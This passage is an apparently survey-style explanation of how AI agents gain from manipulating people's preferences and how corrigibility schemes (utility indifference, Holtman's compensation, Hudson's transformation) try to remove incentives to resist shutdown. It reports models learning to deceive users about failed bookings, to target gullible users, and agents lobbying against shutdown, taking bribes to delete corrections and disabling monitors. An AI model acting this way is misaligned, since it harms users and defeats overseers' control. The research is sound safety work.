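The horizon also determines whether influence pays. An agent with the real-time objective, for instance, influences Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about permanent changes of mind applies to problems without chance. Call the person's cognitive state θ_A before the change and θ_B after it. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the first state of the world and s′ the state just after the influence. Suppose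 that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(ρ, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies ρ that never influence her. Then, if H is large enough, every best policy under the real-time objective influences her.

The proof uses a policy that takes the shortest route to the point where influence is possible, influences her, and then follows π. Over h steps, its lead over any policy that leaves her alone exceeds ε × h once h is large enough. A finite problem has only finitely many such policies to consider, so some horizon is long enough for it to beat them all. The theorem doesn't give the length of that horizon, and it doesn't cover reversible changes of mind.

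Finally, an agent with a short horizon can overlook the later harm its influence causes. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender shows a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first, but it disillusions the user, who then values the recommendations less. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows her clickbait because it ignores her later disappointment. With a longer horizon, it shows news until the last step, then switches to clickbait because there are no later rewards left to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

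Together, these effects can make influence the higher-reward choice only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and doing nothing totals 5. The totals are 10 and 6 over six steps, 19 and 15 over fifteen, and 15 and 16 over sixteen. The agent therefore influences the person if its horizon is from six to fifteen steps, and a designer who tested it only at five and sixteen would not see this. When several kinds of influence are possible, changing the horizon can also replace one with another. For example, a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to make causing addiction worthwhile.

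It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time, but the session's length also depends on later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain its predictions on the results, its policy improves with each round. With accurate enough predictions, it ends up with the policy that a system planning over the whole session would find. Real predictions are less accurate and users' circumstances change, so how closely actual recommenders approach that policy is an open question.

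### Four objectives that limit influence

The myopic objective uses the shortest possible horizon. At each step t, the agent maximises

E[ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) ]

and ignores everything after that step. It gains nothing from influence that would pay only later, but it can still gain from influence that pays at once, as clickbait does. It also can't prepare for anything, which rules out much of what people want from an assistant.

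The natural-shift objective keeps the long horizon and changes the judge. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) ].

Each step is scored according to every cognitive state the person could have been in without the agent, weighted by its probability. This is meant to avoid locking in her initial wants, since the states used for scoring change as she would have changed. The agent can't alter these weights, so it can't raise its score by making her easier to please.

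An agent with this objective can still do harm by satisfying the desires a person would have had if left alone. Left alone, Derek would keep his ambition to be a poet, so the agent pushes him into poetry, just as it would under the initial objective. In the clickbait example, a user who had seen only news would still trust the recommender and rate clickbait highly, so the agent shows clickbait at every step, even after the actual user has become disillusioned. The objective also doesn't reward the agent for helping someone develop better desires than she would have reached alone.

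Carroll and colleagues' constrained real-time objective prohibits influence directly. The agent maximises the ordinary real-time score,

E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) ], subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

One approach evaluates each step by what the person wants at that time and forbids the agent from influencing what she will want. The drawback is that almost any useful action may slightly change her desires. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy this rule permits is to do nothing.

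Their other proposal allows influence that nobody would object to. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when cognitive state θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that the person could reach.

The agent picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good by every θ and better by some θ. This rule doesn't compare scores across states of mind, so the scores don't need a common scale. In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career. But an objection from one state of mind is enough to block a policy. For example, an AI personal trainer could never nudge a tired user who objects to nudges, even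 if she would be glad of it after exercising.

### Cutting the path through the person's wants

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes path-specific objectives, which allow the agent to affect the person's wants but give it no reason to use them as a means to its reward. The idea builds on causal influence diagrams, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used to work out which parts of the world an agent could gain from observing or controlling. A diagram has points for the agent's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. For a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control the person's wants only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to her wants and on to its reward. A designer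 can remove the incentive by cutting that path in the model used to score the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example, since it may be unethical to rank them. The market price of an asset is another, since the law may forbid deliberate attempts to move it. Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration, π the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, and ā a default action. The agent scores a by

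E[ U(a, π, Z_ā) ],

where Z_ā is the course that the delicate part would have taken after ā. Everything else develops as it would after a, except that wherever the delicate part matters, the calculation uses Z_ā. The agent's effect on the delicate part therefore can't improve its score.

Their toy problem shows how this differs from a ban on changing things. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary maximiser pushes him into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the default leaves him on the path, the agent takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the short way were still blocked even after a push. But if he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When each action has a 10% chance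 of being random, the agent sometimes pushes him in by accident and then uses the open path. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push, while the ordinary maximiser without random actions gets −1 after the penalty.

This protects the person only if influence the agent has no reason to seek does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hold them against many competing pressures. But if the content that most interests a user also radicalises her, an agent that aims only to interest her will radicalise her. Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly and count this as one, whereas a causal diagram with the path cut shows none.

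The method also requires the designer to draw the right causal diagram, observe states of mind at least in part, and make a moral choice about which parts of the world are delicate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine what the delicate parts would have done while everything else changed. She can calculate this in a simulation or estimate it with further assumptions.

### The two-day verdicts

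The last column below gives the expected value of each agent's plan for Ana's problem when she judges the cup by what she wants as she drinks it.

| Objective | What the agent does | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
| Natural-shift | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
| Constrained real-time | Buys coffee, serves what she asks for | 6.2 |
| Pareto, if she gets tea by default | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
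| Path-specific, by the wants she would have had | Buys coffee, serves what she asks for | 6.2 |
| Path-specific, with her wants frozen at day 1 | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |

None of these agents persuades Ana, but only two buy the coffee. The myopic agent doesn't, because shopping on day 1 costs 1 and brings nothing that day. The natural-shift agent doesn't either, because it values a cup of tea at 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and a cup of coffee at 0.3 × 10 = 3, whatever she asks for. It would serve her tea even if she asked for coffee and there was already coffee in the cupboard.

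The path-specific agent avoids this mistake because it keeps the same chance events when it works out what she would have wanted. It scores the cup by a desire for coffee in the cases where she would have switched by herself, and by a desire for tea in the others. By this measure, buying coffee and serving what she asks for is worth 6.2, and persuading her to want coffee is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. The two objectives also differ if Ana pours away a cup she doesn't want. The natural-shift agent then scores 0.7 × 4.2 = 2.94 if it leaves her alone and serves tea, and 4.2 − 1 = 3.2 if it persuades her to stay with tea, so it persuades her. The path-specific agent gains nothing from persuasion, because its scoring also excludes the effect of her wants on what she drinks.

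The constrained objective gives the intended plan here, but it fixes only the probabilities of her wants and doesn't require that she settle them herself. Suppose coffee costs 3 and the agent may choose at random. With probability 0.3 it persuades her to want coffee and buys it, and otherwise it persuades her to stay with tea. Her wants then have exactly their natural probabilities, which satisfies the constraint. The plan scores 0.3 × (10 − 3 − 1) + 0.7 × (6 − 1) = 5.3, while the best plan that leaves her alone scores 4.2. The agent gains by choosing her wants for her because it then knows in advance whether to go shopping. At the original price of 1, the random plan scores 5.9 and the agent prefers the intended plan.

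Which policies pass the Pareto test depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means serving tea, it scores 6 by Ana's tastes when she wants tea, and every other policy scores less, so nothing else passes. If it means giving her no cup, it scores 0 by her tastes in either state of mind. Three of the eleven policies then pass, and none of them is better than another by her tastes in both states. The three are serving tea without shopping, the intended plan, and buying coffee but serving the opposite of what she asks for. The last passes because the test uses her tastes in each state to score every cup, including those she drinks in the other state.

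### Where the baseline comes from

Real systems rarely have an obvious way to do nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing, because a recommender that ranks by readers' votes would probably show news by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study how social media amplifies content have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. The same feed could therefore count as influencing a user by one baseline but not by another.

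Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to fill in the delicate state. A designer can simulate what would happen under a policy she trusts, write a rule for how the state usually develops, or freeze it as it is now. All three remove the incentive, as would any baseline that the agent's action doesn't affect. But the baseline also determines whose wants the agent serves, so errors in it matter. Freezing Ana's wants removes the agent's motive to persuade her just as well as predicting them does, but it leaves her without coffee.

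This weakens the case for giving natural wants special authority. They help remove the incentive because the agent can't control them, but that doesn't make them good wants. Left alone, Ana would still hear advertisements and her friends' opinions, and someone with unhealthy habits of thought might get worse. People also use tutors and therapists to become different than they would otherwise be. And if Ana has relied on an assistant for years, there may be no clear answer to what she would want without it.

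There is still a modest argument for the baseline, which is roughly the situation people would be in if nobody had built the system. It is reasonable to ask a builder to justify making people worse off than that by their own standards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no policy except doing nothing passes the Pareto test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. But a comparison with doing nothing can't settle which changes of mind are legitimate.

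### Evidence from simulated users

Recommender systems provided the first tests. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences. They also penalised shifts away from baselines they treated as safe, such as users' initial preferences. In their simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to these baselines than unpenalised ones. The predicted evaluations correlated strongly with the true ones and ranked the recommenders in the same order. This comparison was possible because the simulated users' true preferences were known. With real people, a designer can check only whether the model predicts their behaviour, and also needs a theory of how their choices reflect their preferences.

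Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks recommended articles and earned a reward for each click, and the best performers periodically replaced the worst. Users became more loyal when they clicked, and by assumption they grew more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust. Across 100 runs, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still drifted because even random recommendations shifted them somewhat. Accurate recommendations shifted them faster because they repeated the same topics. The simulated users were unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, so removing the incentive solved only part of the problem.

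In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. They repeatedly trained it to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. The conversations came from 128,000 starting prompts and covered therapy-style talk, help with bookings, advice about a risky action, and political questions. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns.

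Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use when users said they were tempted. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and gave bad feedback if it mentioned them. These cases mostly involve pleasing or deceiving people whose wants stay the same. The advice conversations are closer to changing what someone wants. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the dangers, which made them much more likely to go ahead. The simulation then gave them a good experience, so they gave better feedback. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

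Training covered at most two turns, so the results support the claim that a short horizon doesn't remove influence, but they don't show that longer horizons are worse. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Similar harm appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small by current standards, and no real users took part.

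Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users resistant, so that they gave good feedback only for good advice. The rest, called gameable, rewarded harmful encouragement. The users' background descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. This is a problem for any safeguard that measures average drift across a population, since 98% of users would show nothing unusual.

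The safeguards they tried did not reliably help. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on those tests even without the extra safety data. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general prompt, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they kept the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to raise doubts about whether the user should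 take the trip, much as an agent might persuade Ana to stay with tea to avoid buying coffee.

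## Compensating the agent when its goal changes

Soares and colleagues had warned that penalties for bad behaviour can fail in much the same way as the filters on the booking conversations. If a designer penalises deception but the agent still gains from misleading people, it has a reason to look for ways to influence them that her definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They want an agent that gains nothing from manipulation. The indifference method tries to achieve this by compensating the agent for whatever it loses when its goal changes, and deducting whatever it gains.

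The method uses two utility functions, U₁ and U₂, and a signal for the agent to switch from U₁ to U₂. In the original problem, the signal is a press of a shutdown button and U₂ rewards shutting down. For Ana, U₁ values drinks by her desire for tea, U₂ by a desire for coffee, and the signal is that she wants coffee on day 2.

The shutdown button was only an illustration of what researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the work on corrigibility began, wish they had called the preference-learning problem. They say this in online notes to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduced in the post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. They wanted an agent that takes one more yes-or-no answer from people into its preferences. It should not remove the mechanism that does this, manipulate the answer, or work out in advance where its preferences will end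 up and then ignore people who object.

### Deriving the correction

The simplest design scores the agent by U₁ if the signal doesn't come and by U₂ if it does. This gives the agent a reason to bring about whichever case gives it the higher score. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward for shutting down is low enough, the agent will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is high enough, it will give up some reward to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something so harmful that they rush to the button. In Ana's case, this design is the real-time objective, and the agent persuades her to want coffee.

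A designer could try to balance the two cases by hand, making shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on. But she may not know in advance how much carrying on is worth, and that value can change. An agent has more to lose from shutdown if it wins the lottery, and may prefer shutdown after a setback. Armstrong proposed including the balancing calculation in the agent's utility function.

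Soares and colleagues work this out for an agent that takes an action a, observes whether the signal has come, and then takes a second action. Its utility is U₁ if there is no signal and U₂ + f(a) if there is. They choose the correction f(a) so that the agent expects the same total in both cases:

E[ U₁ | no signal; a ] = E[ U₂ | signal; a ] + f(a),

which gives

f(a) = E[ U₁ | no signal; a ] − E[ U₂ | signal; a ].

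The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without the signal. The second subtracts the utility it expects from the new goal. After the signal, f(a) adds the same amount to every remaining option, so the agent chooses whatever U₂ ranks highest.

To see what happens before the signal, let p be the probability that it comes after action a. The expected value of the action is

(1 − p) × E[ U₁ | no signal; a ] + p × ( E[ U₂ | signal; a ] + f(a) ).

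The choice of f(a) makes the bracket equal to E[ U₁ | no signal; a ], so the whole expression reduces to the same expectation and p drops out. An agent that maximises this expectation will not give up any U₁ just to make the signal more or less likely.

For Ana, the correction is easiest to calculate from what is in the house when she changes her mind. The original formula is undefined if the agent persuades her to want coffee, because the signal is then certain and there is no case without the signal to average over.

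| What the agent does on day 1 | Best cup by the desire for tea | Best cup by the desire for coffee | Correction if she wants coffee | Total after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| Buys coffee | 6 | 10 | −4 | 5 |
| Persuades her to want coffee and buys it | 6 | 10 | −4 | 4 |

Each plan earns the agent 6 before costs, regardless of what Ana wants on day 2, so the agent does nothing on day 1. It has no incentive to influence her, but it also won't have coffee to give her if she asks for it.

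### Where the first version fails

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for a utility function that handles a shutdown button:

1. It makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It makes the agent build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
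5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The corrected agent meets the first condition. It also meets the fifth in a sense, since before the signal it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U₁ and is sure the signal won't come. But acting on this false certainty leads it to violate the other three.

Their first counterexample is a coin toss. U₁ is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so an agent that just watches has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[ U₁ | no signal ] rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit to doing damage after bad news, so that people press the button for it. It also has a reason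 to remove anything that would trigger a press after good news.

The other failure concerns what the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery stop on command takes a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, because it prefers whichever action is better by U₁, however slightly, no matter how much worse that action is by U₂. When expected U₂ is lower, the correction subtracts less, so the agent loses nothing by neglecting its second goal.

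Soares and colleagues thought that replacing the conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but they found the neglect of U₂ harder to fix because it is central to how the balancing works. They wrote that Armstrong's own version avoids the neglect but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. They concluded that the shutdown problem was open. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to meet five such conditions with a small set of values, and argues that the set must be small because alignment becomes harder as the number of objectives grows.

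### Working out the payment when the signal comes

The coin trick works because f(a) is an average over everything that might happen without the signal. The designer can prevent the trick by basing the payment on the state of the world when the signal comes. If the coin has landed tails, the agent would have received nothing under U₁, so the payment is zero. The agent then gains nothing from the arm, and watching and building are both worth 5.

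A toy model that a contributor posted online in November 2025 uses a payment of this kind. A man is travelling across London to Tower Bridge, and will receive £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If a woman presses a button, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. The scheme then adjusts his reward for the difference in expected travel time from where he is, so if he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, his reward goes up by £10. He never gains from the button being pressed or left alone. The contributor first thought the idea was new, then found that it was very close to Armstrong's, with a known change that avoids managing the news.

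The contributor thinks this fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals. The Institute's researchers are more pessimistic in their notes, where they argue that one way of repairing the balance amounts to making the agent believe that nobody can press the button, so it will frighten people into pressing it after every setback. That is a good objection to f(a), but it doesn't apply to the traveller. If the button is pressed after he loses ten minutes in traffic, the payment starts from his delayed position, so he doesn't get the ten minutes back. The researchers also want an agent that gives the same button to any robots it builds, and the traveller has no reason to do anything like that.

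Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, developed this kind of payment for agents that earn a reward at each step. When the signal comes in state x, the agent receives

V₁(x) − V₂(x),

where V₁(x) is the total it could expect from then on by pursuing the first goal, and V₂(x) is the total it could expect from the second.

Holtman tested the correction in a simulated car factory. The agent can build ten cars at each step. A petrol car is worth 2 at first, but −2 once people have pressed a button to stop petrol production, and an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can give up one car at a step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without the correction, it lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. With the correction, it built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars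 afterwards, however powerful its lobbying was. Holtman also tried balancing the rewards by hand. The agent stopped lobbying when electric cars were worth exactly 2 after the press, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5.

The same compensation can handle repeated changes. Suppose the goals are numbered in the order in which they take over, and Vₖ(x) is what the agent could expect from state x if it pursued goal k with no further changes. Each time goal k replaces goal k − 1, the agent receives Vₖ₋₁(x) − Vₖ(x). After the last change, the agent expects Vₖ(x) from its new goal, and the compensation brings this to Vₖ₋₁(x), what it would have expected if the previous goal had lasted. The same reasoning applies to each earlier change, working backwards. If Ana went from tea to coffee and back over a week, the agent would never gain by influencing her, but it would also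 never prepare for the next change. Holtman generalised the design in two later papers, one of which describes an agent that meets all the conditions but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

In Soares and colleagues' model, the utility function is outside the world, where nothing can alter it. In Holtman's, it is part of the world and the agent can rewrite it, which Holtman argues changes part of their conclusion about neglect. His agent has a reason to preserve both the correction and the second goal, because the compensation subtracts all the utility that an agent pursuing the second goal properly could get. A successor that pursued it badly would get less than the amount subtracted.

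A large enough bribe can defeat this protection. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then lobbies to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the cat must offer more than 5,000 cars. But the agent may then devote many resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to alter it, even if the threat is not very credible. Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible world, and his proof of the agent's corrigibility assumes that nothing in its surroundings makes changing its reward function worthwhile or unavoidable.

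### Preparing for the new goal

The traveller takes the fastest way to the bridge. He won't spend even one extra second on a route that also passes close to the cathedral, because the payment will make up for any delay in getting there. Holtman's factory agent behaves the same way. At the sixth step it stops production to improve its petrol line, although it can predict that the button press will come before it uses the improvement. In another run, the agent can predict that something will disable its equipment for electric cars at the tenth step. It could prevent this by building one fewer car at the third step, but it doesn't, and after the tenth step it builds nothing.

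The agent also neglects the channel that carries the signal. Suppose Ana sends her day-2 request by phone, and keeping the phone working lowers the agent's score by 0.1 on day 1. If the agent maintains the phone, its total is 5.9. If it doesn't, it never hears that she wants coffee, serves tea as its first goal requires, and scores 6. The agent doesn't break the phone, but it won't give up 0.1 to keep it working.

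Holtman addresses the missing equipment by adding a penalty to the first goal. At each step, the agent checks how much it could achieve if it switched to the second goal. If the amount is below a threshold, it loses 10,000. The penalty applies whether or not the button is ever pressed, so it creates no motive to lobby. With the penalty, the factory agent protects its equipment for electric cars. It also avoids building a second petrol line that would ignore stop commands, whereas without the penalty it would be indifferent to building one. But because the second goal counts only finished petrol cars, the penalty doesn't stop the agent from building an unstoppable line that makes petrol engines. For such cases, Holtman relies mainly on agents preferring subordinates that they can redirect when plans change.

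*Simplifying Corrigibility*, an online essay replying to Soares and colleagues, removes the fourth condition from the definition. It argues that building an uncorrectable machine is a disaster of the same sort as diverting an asteroid towards Earth, and that a utility function can rule out both by favouring small, reversible effects. On this view, only the willingness to accept a new goal needs special treatment, because a ranking of outcomes can't express it straightforwardly. This is a reasonable answer for disasters, although its author knows of no method that is ready to use. But it does little for ordinary preparation. Leaving Ana without coffee is neither drastic nor irreversible, so an agent that favours small effects could still skip the shopping.

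It's also unclear how much effort the agent should put into preparation. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between the fourth and fifth conditions, because an agent that preserves its ability to shut down can't devote everything to its normal goal. But an agent ordered to preserve that ability above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop.

Holtman suggests using silence as the signal to change goals. A control centre sends the agent regular messages, signed with a secret key, that allow it to keep its first goal. If the messages stop, the agent switches to the second. If people neglect the channel, the agent therefore shuts down, which is probably the safer mistake. This wouldn't work for Ana, because the agent can't learn from silence which drink she wants. A compensated agent is also only indifferent to the signal, so the designer must make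 sure that the agent would lose utility by tampering with the channel. In Holtman's simulations, the agent pressed or disabled the button as soon as doing so produced slightly more cars.

### Scoring the agent as if it had refused

A more recent proposal lets the agent refuse a new goal but rewards it for not refusing. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, introduces it with an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off the direct path disables such requests. The designers want the agent to take the direct path and shut down if asked. If they let it refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and ignores them. If they forbid refusal, it first makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back to the tile to trigger a request.

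Hudson's transformation turns almost any goal into one that produces this behaviour, in four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse updates to its goal at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them.
2. Predict the total that each action would bring by the original goal if the agent refused updates, and score the action by that prediction whether the agent refuses or accepts.
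3. Add a small bonus for accepting.
4. Have the agent maximise only the score of its present action, and give it that score when it chooses, before the action has any effect.

Write a₀ for taking action a while refusing updates, and a₁ for taking the same action while accepting them. In state s the new reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × i, where i is 0 or 1.

Here Q(s, a₀) is the predicted total score under the original goal, and δ is the bonus. Suppose the direct path is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests, and the detour is worth 8. Taking the direct path and accepting requests then scores 10 + δ, more than any alternative.

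The fourth step makes the agent myopic. If it also optimized for later scores, it would have an incentive to keep the goal that provides them. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' myopic agent, which is scored only on the current step's reward, this agent can still pursue distant targets, because Q includes their value.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same if it were certain to keep that goal through every update from the designated channels. He proves that the transformed goal always has this property, provided the original goal assigns no value to which goal the agent has. The score depends only on what would happen if the agent refused updates, so guaranteeing that the agent will keep its goal does not change which actions score best.

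The theorem also shows that the agent loses nothing, as measured by its original goal, before the first request for an update. This part also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. That assumption could fail if people treat agents differently because of their goals, though Hudson expects people to cooperate more with corrigible agents.

Under this definition of "corrigible", preparing for a change of goal can count as corrigible only if the original goal already values the preparation. An agent that buys coffee only because Ana might change her mind would stop buying it if its present goal were certain to last, so its goal is not corrigible in Hudson's sense. For the machines an agent builds, Hudson writes the required values into the original goal. An extended version lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf and penalises it for building any that lack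 the same property, but it assumes a known list of the actions that would create such machines.

The transformation also depends on good predictions. A trained agent has to learn Q, and a predictor rewarded for accuracy may steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson suggests removing this incentive by making two predictors compete. Preventing updates by other means must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, for the same reason as in Holtman's factory. Hudson's method does allow for an agent that knows it exists and can be changed. He says that an earlier proposal by Orseau and Armstrong, in which the agent follows its original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and the signals.

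Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks. In a version of the grid problem, the tile sent a request 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests in one setting and 92% in another. None of the other training methods reached 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse disabled the tile first in 63% and 80% of tests.

In a second problem, agents collected fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit could trigger an update. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in at least 95% of tests, while ordinary agents refused in about 95%. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well when there was plenty of fruit, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

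He also described the transformed goal in words to three language models that were working on coding tasks under a monitor. The rate at which they disabled the monitor fell from 73% to 1%. This is weak evidence for the method, because the description included an instruction not to disable the monitor. The grid experiments are a better test, because the agents had to learn the behaviour from their rewards.

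### The two-day verdicts

The transformation leads to the same plan as full compensation when applied to Ana's day-1 desire for tea. Doing nothing and accepting updates scores 6 + δ, while buying coffee and accepting them scores 5 + δ. On day 2 the agent accepts its new goal but has no coffee to serve.

If the designer transforms a tracking goal instead, the agent goes back to persuading Ana. A tracking goal stays the same when she switches to coffee, so the agent has no update to accept or refuse, and Q is still highest, at 8, for persuading her to want coffee and buying it. When readers of *Simplifying Corrigibility* raised goals of this kind, its author replied that the agent would need something extra to make it indifferent to what the person wants. One reader answered that people also want not to be manipulated, but the author doubted that an imperfectly specified agent would always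 give that wish enough weight. The table of values in Ana's problem doesn't include that wish, so the agent needs the extra component.

Holtman also tried paying only 90% of the correction, so that the agent would take some account of what happens after the signal. The factory agent then avoided building an unstoppable line, but it began to lobby a little. For Ana, let λ be the fraction of the correction that the agent receives. The plans score as follows:

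- Doing nothing: 4.2 + 1.8λ
- Buying coffee and serving what she asks for: 6.2 − 1.2λ
- Persuading her to want coffee and buying it: 8 − 4λ
- Persuading her to stay with tea: 5

The intended plan is best only if λ is between about 0.643 and 0.667. Above that range the agent doesn't buy coffee, and below it the agent persuades her to want some.

Holtman's penalty for being unprepared works better here. Without coffee in the house, the agent could not satisfy a desire for coffee, so it incurs the penalty unless it goes shopping. Any penalty above 1 makes it buy the coffee, and it still has no reason to persuade her.

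| Design | What the agent does | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Change of goal without compensation | Persuades her to want coffee and serves it | 8 |
| Full compensation | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
| Transformation of the day-1 goal | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
| 65% of the compensation | Buys coffee, serves what she asks for | 6.2 |
| Full compensation and a penalty of 3 for having no coffee | Buys coffee, serves what she asks for | 6.2 |

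The size of the penalty matters if the price of coffee changes. With a penalty of 10,000, the agent would buy coffee at a price of 5, although having it ready is worth only 0.3 × 10 = 3 to Ana on average. With a penalty of 3, it would buy coffee only when the price is below 3. To set the penalty, the designer needs to know how likely Ana is to switch if the agent leaves her alone. If the penalty instead used the probability after the agent had acted, persuading her to stay with tea would reduce the penalty to zero. That plan would score 5, the same as buying the coffee, and the agent would choose it whenever persuasion cost slightly less than shopping.

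## Rewarding the agent for serving whichever want might arise

Holtman's penalty gets Ana her coffee only if somebody works out in advance how much to penalize being unprepared. A more direct approach scores the agent on how well it would do if she wanted coffee and how well it would do if she wanted tea, then adds the two scores in fixed proportions. The agent can't change the proportions, so it has no reason to change what she wants, but it has a reason to be ready for either drink. To turn this into a formula, a designer must define precisely what "if she wanted coffee" means.

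### Setting a variable from outside

In a causal graph of Ana's problem, drawn like the diagrams behind path-specific objectives, the main arrows are

persuasion → what Ana wants on day 2 → value of the cup ← drinks in the house ← shopping.

Other arrows run to her want from everything else that shapes her tastes, and one runs from her want to the drink the agent serves.

An intervention on a variable removes every arrow that points into it and sets it to a chosen value. Setting Ana's want to coffee is usually written do(want = coffee). Everything downstream then follows as normal, so Ana asks for coffee, the agent serves what it has, and she judges the cup by a desire for coffee. Nothing upstream changes, so persuasion still carries a penalty of 1, but it no longer affects her want because the arrow between them has been removed.

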